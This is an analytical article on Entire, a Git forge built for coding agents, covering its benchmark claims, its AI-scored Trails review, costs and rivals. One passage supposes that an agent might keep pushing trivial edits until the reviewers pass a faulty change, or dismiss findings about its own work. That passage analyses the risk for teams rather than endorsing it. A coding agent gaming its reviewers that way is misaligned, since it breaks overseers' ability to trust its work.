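In its July press release, Entire claimed results "up to 25x over competitors such as Cursor Origin", Cursor's Git host. Mitchell explains that the number came from comparing Entire's 586 pushes a second with the 81,000 an hour that Cursor had publicly claimed. Entire's rate comes to 2.1 million an hour, or about 26 times Cursor's. Each company had tested its own system in its own way, so the ratio is weak evidence of which would handle more pushes under equal conditions. In its newsletter the following week, Entire wrote that it had beaten competing platforms "in our tests", which makes the comparison sound more direct than it was.

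For the October launch, Entire published rates for itself and four other hosts, which it said it had measured with its own benchmark:

| Host | Pushes per second | Entire's rate divided by this one |
|---|---|---|
| Entire | 418 | 1 |
| Cursor Origin | 65 | 6.4 |
| Pierre | 15 | 27.9 |
| GitLab | 10 | 41.8 |
| GitHub | 4.7 | 88.9 |

The last column gives both of Entire's headline figures, 89 times GitHub's rate and 6 times Cursor's.

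Entire's lead over Cursor shrank mostly because the figure for Cursor rose. Cursor's July claim of 81,000 pushes an hour equals 22.5 a second, and the October figure for Cursor was almost three times as high. Entire's rate also fell by 29 percent, from 586 pushes a second to 418. Entire's rate would have been 9 times Cursor's if only Cursor's figure had changed, and 18.6 times if only Entire's had. Origin, Cursor's service, may have become faster, or the July claim may have understated its speed.

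Entire's lower rate is harder to explain. The company may have used different settings, or its network may have been busier after three months of new users. Its home page lists the rates without the number of agents, push size or test length, all of which Entire gave in July. The October comparison is still better because Entire says it used the same tool on every host.

That tool is forgemark, which Entire released in July under a license that lets anyone use and change it. It sends many pushes to a Git host at once and measures throughput (how many the host accepts per second) and latency (how long each takes). Users can vary the workload, the number of simultaneous clients, the size of the repository and the type of branch.

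The claim of "89 times faster" is about throughput, so a developer who pushes one commit might not notice any difference. GitHub's low rate only becomes a problem when many agents push to the same repository.

Entire wrote forgemark, ran the tests and chose which results to publish. The October figures are still more credible than the "25x" claim because forgemark is open source, so a competitor could repeat the comparison and object if it was unfair. There is no sign that anyone independent has repeated it. Nesbitt and Kelly both attributed the figures to Entire.

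GitHub's 4.7 may also partly reflect a deliberate limit. Entire's documentation mentions GitHub's "push rate limits", and a test that hit one would measure the limit as well as GitHub's servers. An agent has to wait either way, but GitHub could raise a limit much faster than it could rebuild its storage. GitHub is also rebuilding its storage, and published more details on 5 November, so the October figure may soon be out of date.

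Cursor reports much higher speeds than Entire measured for it. On Amazon's standard storage, Cursor reports up to 120 pushes a second to the repository that holds its own code. On faster, more specialized storage, it reports more than 300. Entire's 418 would be about 3.5 times the first rate and less than 1.4 times the second. Cursor has as much reason as Entire to present its own product favorably, and it may not give ordinary customers its fastest setup. Still, the size of Entire's lead depends heavily on which version of Origin someone tests.

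### Enroute's 7,600 pushes a second

Entire calls its network "the fastest Git network on Earth". Thirteen days before the October launch, Enroute's *Everyone is doing Git on S3 wrong* (2026) reported more than 7,600 pushes a second to a single repository, about 18 times Entire's rate.

According to Nesbitt, many newer Git hosts send all of a repository's pushes through one main server, and every other server keeps a full copy on its disk. He says Enroute instead keeps a short shared log of where each branch points and which blocks of stored data belong to the repository. Several servers agree on the order of the log's entries. The blocks never change, so the servers have much less to coordinate for each push.

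Enroute also rearranges incoming data so that later reads need fewer requests to storage. In a test using the Linux source code, shallow clones from Enroute were more than twice as fast as those from an ordinary Git server, but full clones were about 17 percent slower. That would suit agents that need only recent code, while a developer who wants the whole history would wait slightly longer.

Rickard, who is building a competing Git server called Corigin, also reports higher numbers than Entire. In *Pushing 4.7M Commits an Hour*, he describes testing Corigin with 1,408 branches of one repository and measuring 4.79 million pushes an hour, with a median time of 322 milliseconds. He also reports 27.8 million clones an hour, almost 49 times Entire's July figure, but the repository he cloned held only a starter template for websites.

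Each company chose its own hardware, repository and number of clients, so these results don't prove that Enroute or Corigin is faster than Entire. But Entire used the same kind of comparison for its "25x" claim in July, and by that standard it would now be well behind. At launch, Entire claimed more narrowly to be the fastest forge "in product today", which might exclude a server without the review tools of a full forge. The October table leaves out Enroute and Corigin, so it can't show that Entire is the fastest Git network anywhere.

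### How many pushes does one repository need?

If every agent pushes once a minute, 418 pushes a second is enough for about 25,000 agents working in the same repository, while GitHub's 4.7 is enough for about 280. A company with 50 developers who each run five agents would stay under GitHub's measured rate, as long as the agents didn't all push at once.

Even very heavy users seem to need far less than Entire offers. Anthropic's busiest reported day had 30,401 merges, or about one every three seconds. When the Bun project rewrote its software in the programming language Rust with the help of agents, it made 695 commits an hour for two weeks, according to Rickard, or about one every five seconds. The hosts had to handle more than these figures suggest, because both are averages and agents may push many times before anyone merges their work. But Entire's rate is more than a thousand times Anthropic's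 average for merges.

The 2.9 billion monthly commits that Dolezal cites for GitHub come to about 1,100 a second across the site. In its October test, Entire sent more than a third as many pushes per second to one repository. GitHub's load is spread over a huge number of repositories, and a test of a single busy one doesn't show how Entire would handle that. Cursor points out that agents also create vast numbers of small repositories, many of which they soon throw away. A host then has to store and track millions of projects that hardly anyone uses, which is a different problem from accepting pushes quickly.

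Rickard argues that current habits are a poor guide to what agents will need. He expects the best software teams to throw away far more code than they merge, and every agent to work on its own branch and save a copy of its work after each turn. He cites a C compiler that Anthropic built with 2,000 Claude Code sessions. If those sessions had all run at once and each had pushed once a minute, they would have produced 33 pushes a second, more than Entire measured for GitHub, GitLab or Pierre but half of what it measured for Cursor. Rickard, like Dohmke, is selling a server for this kind of work, but Anthropic's project shows that at least one company already uses agents on that scale.

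For now, a team that runs thousands of agents on one codebase has a good reason to test Entire or one of its faster-sounding competitors. Most other teams would benefit more from nearby mirrors that keep working when GitHub fails, which wouldn't require moving their code. Dolezal warns that changing hosts won't necessarily fix whatever is slowing a team down. If changes wait two days for review, a faster push will save almost no time.

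## How does Entire review code without pull requests?

Entire replaces the pull request with the Trail, a page that shows scores from several AI reviewers in place of a pull request's conversation. The reviewers check every push, and a change can merge once it meets the team's conditions. The scores may well help people choose which changes to read closely, but Entire has not shown that a change with a good score is safe to merge unread.

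According to Cornelißen's summary, Dohmke complained in his October launch post, *The Git Forge for Agent-Human Collaboration*, that agents' comments crowd out the information a person needs to decide whether to merge. After a few rounds of review and fixes, a pull request may hold dozens of comments about problems that no longer exist.

### One change, from goal to merge

Suppose the online shop from the retry-limit example now wants its program to save failed orders and send them again later. A developer opens a Trail and writes the goal "Never lose an order when the payment server is down." She could also have started the Trail from code an agent had already pushed. Either way, according to Entire, the goal stays with the work until it merges, so reviewers can compare the code with the goal. One of the sample scores on Entire's home page is "Intent drift", which presumably measures how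 far the code has departed from the goal.

The shop keeps its website and its payment program in separate repositories, and this change affects both. One Trail can cover the changes in both repositories. On GitHub, the developer would open a pull request in each repository and link the two herself.

A coding agent writes a first version and pushes it. The push starts several review agents, which work independently and each give a score with reasons. Cornelißen reports that Entire uses the scores "Security", "Slop" (programmers' word for careless AI output) and "Human Review Required" in many of its own repositories. A team can also set up its own reviewers, either on Entire's website or in a configuration file in the repository. A shop, for example, might add one that checks only its payment code.

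In this imagined case, the security reviewer gives a bad score because the program saves customers' card numbers unencrypted. It also files a finding, a report of one specific fault that gives its severity and location in the code. Another reviewer files a low-severity finding about a misspelled error message. Entire's own examples range about as widely in severity, from an export feature that skips a permission check, letting anyone signed in read other teams' discussions, to long invoice amounts that overlap a badge on narrow screens.

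The coding agent reads the findings, encrypts the card numbers, corrects the spelling and pushes again, and all the reviewers run again. On its home page, Entire advises developers to "Let your agents loop until evals are green", where the evals are the reviewers' scored checks. The Trail shows the six most recent runs, so the developer can see whether the scores have settled.

Finally, the change has to meet the repository's conditions for merging, called gates, which can include passing CI, approval from people, and no open findings. Somebody has to fix each finding or dismiss it with a reason. Two outside companies, Buildkite and Depot, supply the CI, and both offer commands that are supposed to convert a team's existing GitHub Actions workflows. In Entire's own example of a finished review, a Trail is "Ready" after a named person has approved it, all five checks have passed, and no finding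 blocks the merge.

GitHub can already run tests, block a merge and require approvals. Trails mainly change the order in which developers see information. A developer first sees the goal, the scores and the unresolved problems, and can then look at the edited lines or the agent session behind them.

### Trails on top of GitHub

A team can try this without moving its code. A Trail also works on a GitHub repository that Entire mirrors, where it sits on top of an ordinary pull request.

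Entire was working this way months before the launch. In May, dipree (2026), a contributor to its command-line tool, proposed commands in *feat* for listing a Trail's findings, changing their status and applying patches. The proposal was a GitHub pull request that linked to Trail 425. If Entire numbers its Trails in order, it had opened hundreds by then. That is a decent amount of practice, though all of it was by people building the product.

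Entire had also offered a simpler AI review in its command-line tool. Its guide *Review and recap agent work* explains how to set up Claude Code and Codex as reviewers, with Codex also serving as the judge that combines their reports into a verdict. The guide tells developers to compare the faults several agents found with those only one found.

Other companies are adding similar tools to GitHub's existing pull request page. Dash0's *AutoMerge approves your pull requests*, a changelog entry of 6 November, describes AI evaluators that score every pull request and approve the ones that meet a team's rules. AutoMerge starts in a "Dry run", where it only comments with the decision it would have made, so a team can easily compare its decisions with their own before trusting it.

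Later that month, Anthropic released a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review GitHub pull requests (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*). Anthropic itself has largely stopped using pull requests, but it evidently expects its customers to keep using them for a while.

These products make it hard to argue that scored reviews need a new forge. They may need a better review page, which GitHub could build by collapsing the agents' comments and showing a summary at the top. Entire has the advantage of being able to design the page, the storage and the merge rules together, but GitHub could do the same.

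### What a review costs

Hosting, Trails and the preconfigured machines that run the reviewers are free during the preview. Customers pay only for the tokens the review agents use, in advance. Each account gets a one-time $100 credit, which requires no credit card and expires after 90 days. Cornelißen notes that Entire has not said whether hosting, Trails and the machines will stay free after the preview.

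Every push starts every reviewer, so the total cost is roughly the number of pushes times the number of review agents times the cost of one run. For illustration, the table assumes that each agent run costs 20 cents in tokens. That price is a guess, and a run could cost many times more with a large change or an expensive model.

| Pushes a day | Review agents | Runs a day | Cost a day | How long $100 lasts |
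|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 60 | $12 | 8 days |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | $60 | 40 hours |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | $120 | 20 hours |
| 1,000 | 6 | 6,000 | $1,200 | 2 hours |

With three reviewers, a push costs 60 cents, so the starting credit covers 166 pushes. The 90-day limit matters only to someone who pushes less than about twice a day. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, the reviews pay for themselves when they save her more than about 22 seconds of reading per push.

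The reviews could become expensive because a fix can trigger another full round, as happened when the coding agent in the example corrected a misspelled message. An agent that pushes after every small repair might start ten rounds for one change. Cornelißen suggests counting the runs in the first few weeks.

Individual runs also differ in cost. Upsun's *Follow your AI agent spend from top-up to the Usage page*, which explains a competing prepaid service, divides the price of a code review into model tokens and the agent's running time. Entire currently charges only for the tokens, so it is most likely paying for the machine time out of its seed money and could start charging for it later.

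When the credit runs out, the review agents stop and everything else keeps working. A team should find out what its gates do then, because a gate that checks only for open findings might pass a change that has no findings only because no agent reviewed it.

### Who else sees the code

Claude Code and Codex review the code in sandboxes rather than on Entire's own servers. A sandbox is an isolated, temporary machine where an agent can run unfamiliar code without endangering anything else. Nesbitt and Cornelißen both say Daytona and E2B supply the sandboxes.

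A company that turns on Trails therefore shares its code with businesses besides Entire. The sandbox supplier holds a copy while the review runs, and Anthropic or OpenAI presumably receives any code the agent sends to its model. European companies usually have to list the outside firms that handle personal data for them, and Cornelißen advises adding these businesses to the list.

This complicates Dohmke's promise of digital sovereignty, because choosing Frankfurt for a repository doesn't determine where a sandbox runs. In its privacy policy, Entire says it will process data from the European Economic Area within the area where possible, and it provides for standard contract clauses when data goes elsewhere. Cornelißen found no link to a standard data processing agreement, which European companies need before a supplier handles personal data for them. Customers have to request one by email.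 Cornelißen would try Trails on an unimportant repository first and ask for the agreement before using it on code connected with customers.

### Is review really the bottleneck?

Smith calls the queue of pull requests the new constraint on software teams. In an earlier article, *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* (2026), Smith cites Mitch Ashley, an analyst at The Futurum Group, who says that agents' commits are creating "verification debt". The phrase is modeled on "technical debt", the future work programmers take on when they cut corners, and presumably means code that somebody has accepted but still needs to check.

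Anthropic, Dash0 and Entire all sell a remedy for this bottleneck, so their agreement that it exists is weak evidence. Agent-drafted pull requests on GitHub rose sixfold between March and September, which is better evidence because the number of people who can review them has surely not grown as fast.

A long queue doesn't prove that bad code is getting through, though, and the best available study gives some reason to doubt that it is. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, but the share that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise.

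This counts against the idea that pull requests break down as soon as agents arrive. A doubling is also not a trivial test, because GitHub's total seems to have grown by about two and a half times between March and September.

But a steady revert rate is only limited reassurance. If developers reverted 2 percent of pull requests both before and after the number doubled, they went from reverting 2 out of 100 to 4 out of 200, and users met twice as many of those faults. The revert rate also leaves out faults that developers repair with a new change and security holes that nobody has noticed. And the study covers only one company, which may have been unusually well prepared for such an order.

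Dohmke's premise is partly right. Agents produce more than people can read carefully, and a page full of their comments is plausibly a bad place to make a decision. It is much less clear whether ordinary review now lets through a larger share of faults.

### Can a person merge on the score?

Entire's promise that developers can merge without reading every line is most appealing for huge changes. One sample branch on its home page adds 832 lines and deletes 41,678. Reviewers are unlikely to read a change that size in full, and without a score they would just skim it.

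Some teams have already gone further. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, writing as simonw, 2026) described a team at the software company StrongDM whose agents work from specifications and test scenarios and finish "without human review". That was in February, eight months before Entire released Trails. The example shows that a company is willing to work this way, but not that its software is as good as software people have reviewed.

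A score's usefulness depends on how often the reviewers are wrong. If 50 of 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and the reviewers catch 80 percent of those but wrongly flag 10 percent of the sound ones, they would flag 40 faulty changes and 95 sound ones. People would read 135 changes instead of 1,000, but 10 changes with serious faults would be merged with good scores.

Ten missed faults may be too many for a bank but acceptable for a game. The fair comparison is with how many people would miss, and a tired reviewer with 1,000 changes to check might easily miss more than ten. If so, using the scores would make the team's software safer as well as save time. None of these percentages comes from Entire, which has published speed tests for its hosting but apparently no figure for how many faults its reviewers find.

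Entire could produce a benchmark score for its AI reviewer. On 5 October, GitHub published *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), an open benchmark for AI code reviewers built from representative GitHub pull requests. *ReviewBench* uses several sources to establish which faults a good reviewer should report. GitHub chose the test and also sells an AI reviewer, so Entire might prefer a different benchmark, but customers would learn more from either score than from a green badge.

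*Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review* (Zeng et al., 2025) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 manually checked GitHub pull requests and found that they performed poorly. Combining several reviews of the same change improved their score by up to 44 percent on a measure that rewards finding real faults and penalizes false alarms. Models have improved greatly since then, so the poor overall performance is out of date. The benefit of combining reviews is more likely to have lasted, and it supports Entire's decision to run several agents on each push.

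The scores are also harder to interpret than they look. Entire's sample Trail shows "Risk" at 7 percent, "Intent drift" at 3 percent and "Test coverage" at 84 percent. Test coverage is normally measured as the share of the code that runs during tests, whereas the risk score is an AI model's estimate. If 7 percent means that about seven in every 100 such changes cause problems, a team merging 100 a day would have about seven problems a day. If it only means "low", the number adds no information. A team can find out which is true by recording the scores for a few months and checking which changes later caused problems.

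Looping "until evals are green" also gives a faulty change repeated chances to pass. Suppose a reviewer misses a particular fault one time in five, at random. An agent that kept pushing trivial edits until it got a good score would get the fault through within five runs about 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

Findings are a good defense against this if they stay open until somebody fixes or dismisses them, because one lucky run then doesn't help. But the commands that dipree proposed in May for "agent-native findings" included changing a finding's status, so a coding agent might be able to dismiss a finding about its own work. A careful team would let only people dismiss serious findings.

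### Would several reviewers miss the same fault?

Using several reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. In the example with 1,000 changes, one reviewer missed 10 of the 50 serious faults. A second reviewer that also misses 20 percent, independently of the first, would leave only 2 undetected. If it misses the same faults, all 10 still get through even though the team has paid for two reviews.

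Different models probably miss some of the same faults, but not all of them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same errors, even when different companies had built them. The study didn't test code review, and overlooking a fault isn't quite like picking a wrong answer. Still, the results are a reason to expect a second reviewer to catch fewer faults than it would if the reviewers' errors were independent.

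Entire does at least use agents from two companies. Giving Claude Code three sets of instructions would make its reviewers look for different things, but they would all share one model's gaps in knowledge. Claude Code and Codex also write much of the code they would review on Entire, so at least one reviewer of each change should come from a different company than the agent that wrote it.

Some faults would get past any number of reviewers because the necessary fact isn't in the code. The shop's program now saves failed orders and sends them again. If the payment server took the money just before the connection broke, the second attempt will charge the customer twice unless the payment company recognizes duplicates. Whether it does may depend on a contract that no agent has seen. Every score could still be green, because the code meets the goal of never losing an order.

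A developer who had dealt with that payment company might spot the problem in a minute, if she looked. The "Human Review Required" score is meant to show when she should look, but an AI reviewer produces that score too, so it can reflect only the dangers the reviewer detects. The shop would do better to require a person's approval for every change to payments, whatever the scores.

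## What would make developers leave GitHub for Entire?

Companies that run many coding agents on private code would gain the most from Entire and lose the least by leaving GitHub. Open-source projects are harder to move because they depend on outside contributors who already have GitHub accounts. There seem to be no public figures on how many companies or open-source projects have switched.

### What keeps projects on GitHub

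Developers have plenty of places to host a repository but very few to host an open-source community, according to *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement* (Maganti, 2026). Lalit Maganti, a software developer, thinks developers stay on GitHub because contributors already have accounts there, share habits, and can discover projects.

Maganti has run his own forge for years with Gitea, which people can install on their own servers. It works well for his personal projects, but he wouldn't use it for anything he wanted strangers to contribute to. Someone who finds a small bug in a GitHub project usually already has an account and knows how to report it. On his server, they would first have to create another account and learn how the forge works and what he expects in a report. He suspects most people wouldn't bother, and admits he wouldn't either.

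Finding new projects has become a weaker reason to stay on GitHub. Maganti used to discover them through his GitHub feed, which showed him what people he followed had "starred", or publicly bookmarked. GitHub has since redesigned the feed, and he now almost never visits it.

Tools also tie developers to GitHub. In *The forge we deserve*, developer Tao Bojlén wants the open-source world to move on from GitHub but still loves that most of the tools he uses connect to it (Bojlén, 2026). Smaller hosts have to wait for toolmakers to add support for them. Two days after Entire opened its platform, Nesbitt described a new library that lets programs work with 11 forges, including Cursor Origin and Tangled but not Entire. The library's first version came out before Entire's launch, so its author may not have got to Entire yet.

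Much of this matters less to a company with private code. It doesn't need strangers to find its repositories, and it can tell its whole staff to open new accounts. It still has to replace its integrations and retrain people, but it doesn't have to persuade thousands of volunteers to move.

### Why people left in 2026

The best-known departure of the year was Ghostty, a terminal program. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, announced in late April that the project would leave GitHub because of frequent outages. In a passage Maganti quotes, Hashimoto wrote that a GitHub Actions failure had stopped him from reviewing pull requests for about two hours that day. He also answered people who point out that Git is distributed, saying that his problem was with the services around Git, such as issues (GitHub's pages for bug reports and requests), pull requests and Actions.

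Hashimoto was talking to several commercial and open-source hosts and planned to move gradually. Maganti finds it telling that such a prominent project had to shop around because it had no obvious place to go.

Entire couldn't have hosted Ghostty in April, when its only product was the tool that records agent sessions. A mirror on Entire would not have solved Hashimoto's problem, because his pull requests would still have been on GitHub. Moving the whole project would have freed it from GitHub's outages but made it dependent on a much newer host.

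Other people have different complaints:

- **Neglect:** Maganti finds GitHub slow and its large pull requests painful to review, and is frustrated that Copilot appears everywhere while the basic forge seems neglected. GitHub began a public preview of stacked pull requests, which split a big change into a series of small ones, only in July 2026. Large software companies had used them for over a decade.
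- **Software freedom:** Richard Stallman, the founder of the GNU free software project, and the developer Jacob Bachmeyer object to GitHub's policies on principle in *What's Wrong with GitHub?* (Bachmeyer and Stallman, 2026).
- **AI and American law:** Pushin.eu's *Git hosting that never leaves Europe* advertises a platform "built for humans, not AI" that blocks low-quality contributions and stays out of reach of American subpoenas. One Dutch-based developer is building it and plans to open it to everyone in early 2027.

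Entire might attract people who mainly want a host that stays up. It is a poor fit for those tired of AI, because agents review every push to a Trail. It won't satisfy Stallman while its server code is secret. As a Delaware company, it also can't make Pushin.eu's promise about American law.

However, Codeberg, a popular alternative to GitHub, may have sent Entire some customers. Shortly before Maganti wrote in August, Codeberg decided to ban projects that consist mostly of AI-written code. Many developers reacted as if they had lost one of the few plausible replacements for GitHub. Entire is looking for developers who want to leave GitHub and also let agents write most of their code.

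None of these departures shows up in GitHub's totals. Developers pushed code to GitHub 17.9 billion times this year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026). But agents push so often that this number could rise even if many people left.

### How Entire lowers the cost of switching

A team can move to Entire in stages. It can start with a mirror, then try Trails on top of its existing pull requests, and move the repository itself only if it likes the results. Developers keep their usual Git commands throughout.

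CI is often the hardest part of leaving because a team may have years of GitHub Actions workflows, the files that define what Actions builds and tests. Entire's partners Buildkite and Depot offer commands for converting them, but a team will probably still have to fix some by hand because workflows often use ready-made steps that other people wrote for GitHub. Mirrored repositories with large files in Git LFS are also harder to move, because Entire's documented workaround is to keep downloading those files from GitHub.

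Git also carries only the code and its history, so a clone leaves behind the issues, discussions and stars that GitHub keeps outside the repository. Moving a project can take a lot of work, even between similar forges with a tool made for the job. When the programmer Yorick Peterse moved his programming language, Inko, from GitHub to Codeberg, the import tool stalled for about an hour at GitHub's rate limits without any notice, according to Nesbitt's summary. It didn't match GitHub users to Codeberg users, so Peterse had to reassign issues. He also had to set up his own machines for CI, because Codeberg's shared ones were too limited.

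An open-source project might have more trouble on Entire. The home page lists six main features: code hosting, Trails, session storage, memory, search and CI. It doesn't list an issue tracker or a way to follow other developers. Trails can start from a written goal, which would suit a team planning its own work, but they aren't an obvious place for a stranger to report a bug.

Entire itself hasn't fully left GitHub. In August, its command-line tool had a GitHub repository with 7,823 commits, and its home page still links to GitHub for the code of its speed test. This is sensible, since most potential contributors are on GitHub, but it is also a good example of what Maganti describes.

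Mirrors may even help GitHub keep its customers, because a team that uses one has less reason to leave.

### What the other forges offer

Cursor Origin is Entire's closest competitor. The link aggregator Backlist describes it as a version control system that serves large numbers of agents, resolves conflicts between changes automatically, and can be extended by outside programs. Cursor also makes an AI code editor that developers already use every day. Dohmke's own reasoning about Copilot's success implies that a place in the editor gives Cursor an advantage over Entire.

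Pierre's code.storage stores Git repositories for other software. Anirudh, who writes for Tangled, has used it as the storage for an experimental Tangled server. Cloudflare's *Artifacts* is similar and lets customers create "tens of millions of repos". These services suit a company whose product generates repositories, such as an app builder that makes one for each customer's project. They compete with Entire more for agents' traffic than for its human users.

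GitLab is a complete forge that companies can already run on their own servers, an option Entire has only promised. Maganti calls it capable but "incredibly corporate", and finds it worse than GitHub for stumbling across new projects. GitLab is adapting to agents too. Its October release brought general availability to its MCP server, which lets AI models use GitLab through a standard connection.

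Tangled, by contrast, is a federated forge, meaning people can run separate servers whose users can still work together. It uses the AT Protocol, the open standard behind the social network Bluesky, so one account works on every server.

Suppose a project runs its own Tangled server. A stranger finds the project by searching Tangled's website and reports a bug using the account she already has. In the design Anirudh (2026) describes in *The federated code forge*, the project's server stores her report in the repository, next to the code. The website also saves a record in her own account that points to the exact version she wrote. If the project's owner changed her words, the report would no longer match that record. If the project moves to another server, its bug reports and pull requests go with it.

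This directly addresses Maganti's complaint about running his own forge. Many people can each control part of Tangled's network, whereas one company controls Entire's. Tangled is less finished, though. Bojlén called it alpha software in May, and it still had no private repositories at the end of October, which rules it out for most companies.

| Forge | What it offers | Who it suits best |
|---|---|---|
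| Entire | Hosting, saved agent sessions and AI review | Teams that run many agents |
| Cursor Origin | Hosting for agents, from the maker of an AI editor | Teams that already use Cursor |
| Pierre | Git storage for other software | Companies building their own tools |
| GitLab | A complete forge that customers can run themselves | Companies that want control of the machines |
| Tangled | Separate servers with shared accounts | Open-source projects that want to avoid depending on one company |

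### What GitHub announced two days later

GitHub opened its Universe conference on 28 October with products it must have planned long before Entire's launch. The main one was Copilot Fusion, which chooses one or more AI models for each step of a coding task. According to Parikh, its top setting scored within two points of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 Max on an index of coding agents, while costing half as much and taking 40 percent less time per task. Entire has no equivalent because it relies on other companies' agents.

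Several of the smaller announcements overlap with Entire's features. Constantin reports that GitHub's new Copilot app can run agents across several repositories at once. GitHub (2026) also listed, among its releases for the VS Code editor, sessions that a developer can start on her phone, steer from her desk and check on GitHub's website. In another feature, still in preview, several models attempt the same task and a "Judge" model recommends one of the results.

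| Entire's feature | Closest GitHub announcement | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions saved with the code | Copilot sessions that continue on any device | GitHub's feature helps developers continue current work, and Entire's helps them look up old work |
| One Trail for several repositories | Agents that work in several repositories at once | GitHub's feature is for writing code, and Entire's is for reviewing it |
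| AI reviewers that score every push | A model that compares several attempts | The Judge picks the best attempt, which may still be unsafe to merge |
| Fast pushes from many agents | A faster Git system, due in 2027 | Entire's is already available |

GitHub plans to release a faster Git architecture in 2027, according to クラウド Watch's *「GitHub Universe 2026」開幕、最適モデル自動選択機能「Copilot Fusion」のGAを発表 高速化した新Gitアーキテクチャも来年提供へ* (2026). If GitHub keeps to that date, speed will be a clear reason to switch to Entire for between two and fourteen months.

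On 17 November, GitHub also previewed Event Streams, which deals with part of Dohmke's February complaint about rate limits. An agent waiting for a review normally has to check GitHub repeatedly for changes. Checking every ten seconds for two hours takes 720 requests. With Event Streams, the agent opens one connection and GitHub sends an update when a review or test result arrives. Developers have to join a waitlist to try it.

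The change in pricing may matter more to large companies than any of these features. GitHub Enterprise customers can now use all of Copilot without a separate subscription and pay only for the AI they use. Entire's review agents also charge by use, but a company that already buys from GitHub would first have to approve Entire as a new supplier.

### Is anyone using Entire?

Entire does not appear to have published how many people use its platform, how many repositories it hosts or how many customers pay for reviews. No company has publicly said that it moved its main code there.

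There are also no independent trials of the October platform. Nobody seems to have reported an outage since the launch, but Entire may have too few users for one to be noticed.

Published reactions to the launch are mostly news reports, such as InfoQ's *Entire's Git Forge Rethinks Git Collaboration for Coding Agents* (2026), which presents the company's case that pull requests suit agents badly. Cornelißen thinks the idea behind Trails deserves a look, because anyone who piles up agents' reviews in pull requests will recognize the problem. But he was judging the idea and the documentation, and reported no test of his own. The skeptical Hacker News comments date from February and were about the recording tool.

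Entire is still expanding. Cornelißen notes that it opened a British region on 28 October, which shows that the company expects demand there, but not that the demand already exists.

If Entire publishes sign-up numbers, they could overstate how many developers have switched, because the free starting credit may lead many people to create an account, try one Trail and never return. Credits from launch day don't expire until 24 January 2027, so until then even heavy use of the review agents may be weak evidence that people will pay for them. The number of teams that keep their only official copy of a project on Entire would be much better evidence of switching.

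### Would Entire go the way of GitHub?

In May, Bojlén worried that everyone might move to a "hot-new-AI-first-forge" and then watch it decline in 10 to 20 years, as GitHub had. He didn't name Entire, but Entire fits the description. Venture capital funds eventually have to return money to their investors, so they usually need the companies they fund to sell themselves or go public. GitHub also took venture capital before Microsoft bought it.

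Dohmke and his partners had meant to keep HockeyApp independent before they sold it. They may well have been sincere, but a founder's intentions give customers little protection once someone makes a good offer.

Dohmke's pitch in July was that Entire would be an "open, independent, and decentralized platform". He promised an open-source server that customers can run themselves, a branch history that reveals tampering, and branch protection rules that any user's software could check. With the last two, customers could find out if the host had secretly rewritten a branch or ignored the rules.

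If Entire delivers all this, customers would have protection even after a sale. A new owner could stop publishing updates, but it couldn't take back code already released under an open-source license, and other companies could offer the same service. But Entire has not yet released the server's code.

Tangled has also raised venture capital, in a seed round, but Bojlén trusts it more because all of its software is open source and users can keep their data on servers they control. If its developers "start veering off course", other people can run their own version and keep working with everyone else.

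Dohmke's July promise covers the Git server and doesn't mention Trails, which Entire opened to the public later. A customer who left could take the code and any agent sessions stored in the repository. But the scores, findings and approvals in Trails might stay behind, much as issues and pull request discussions do when a project leaves GitHub.
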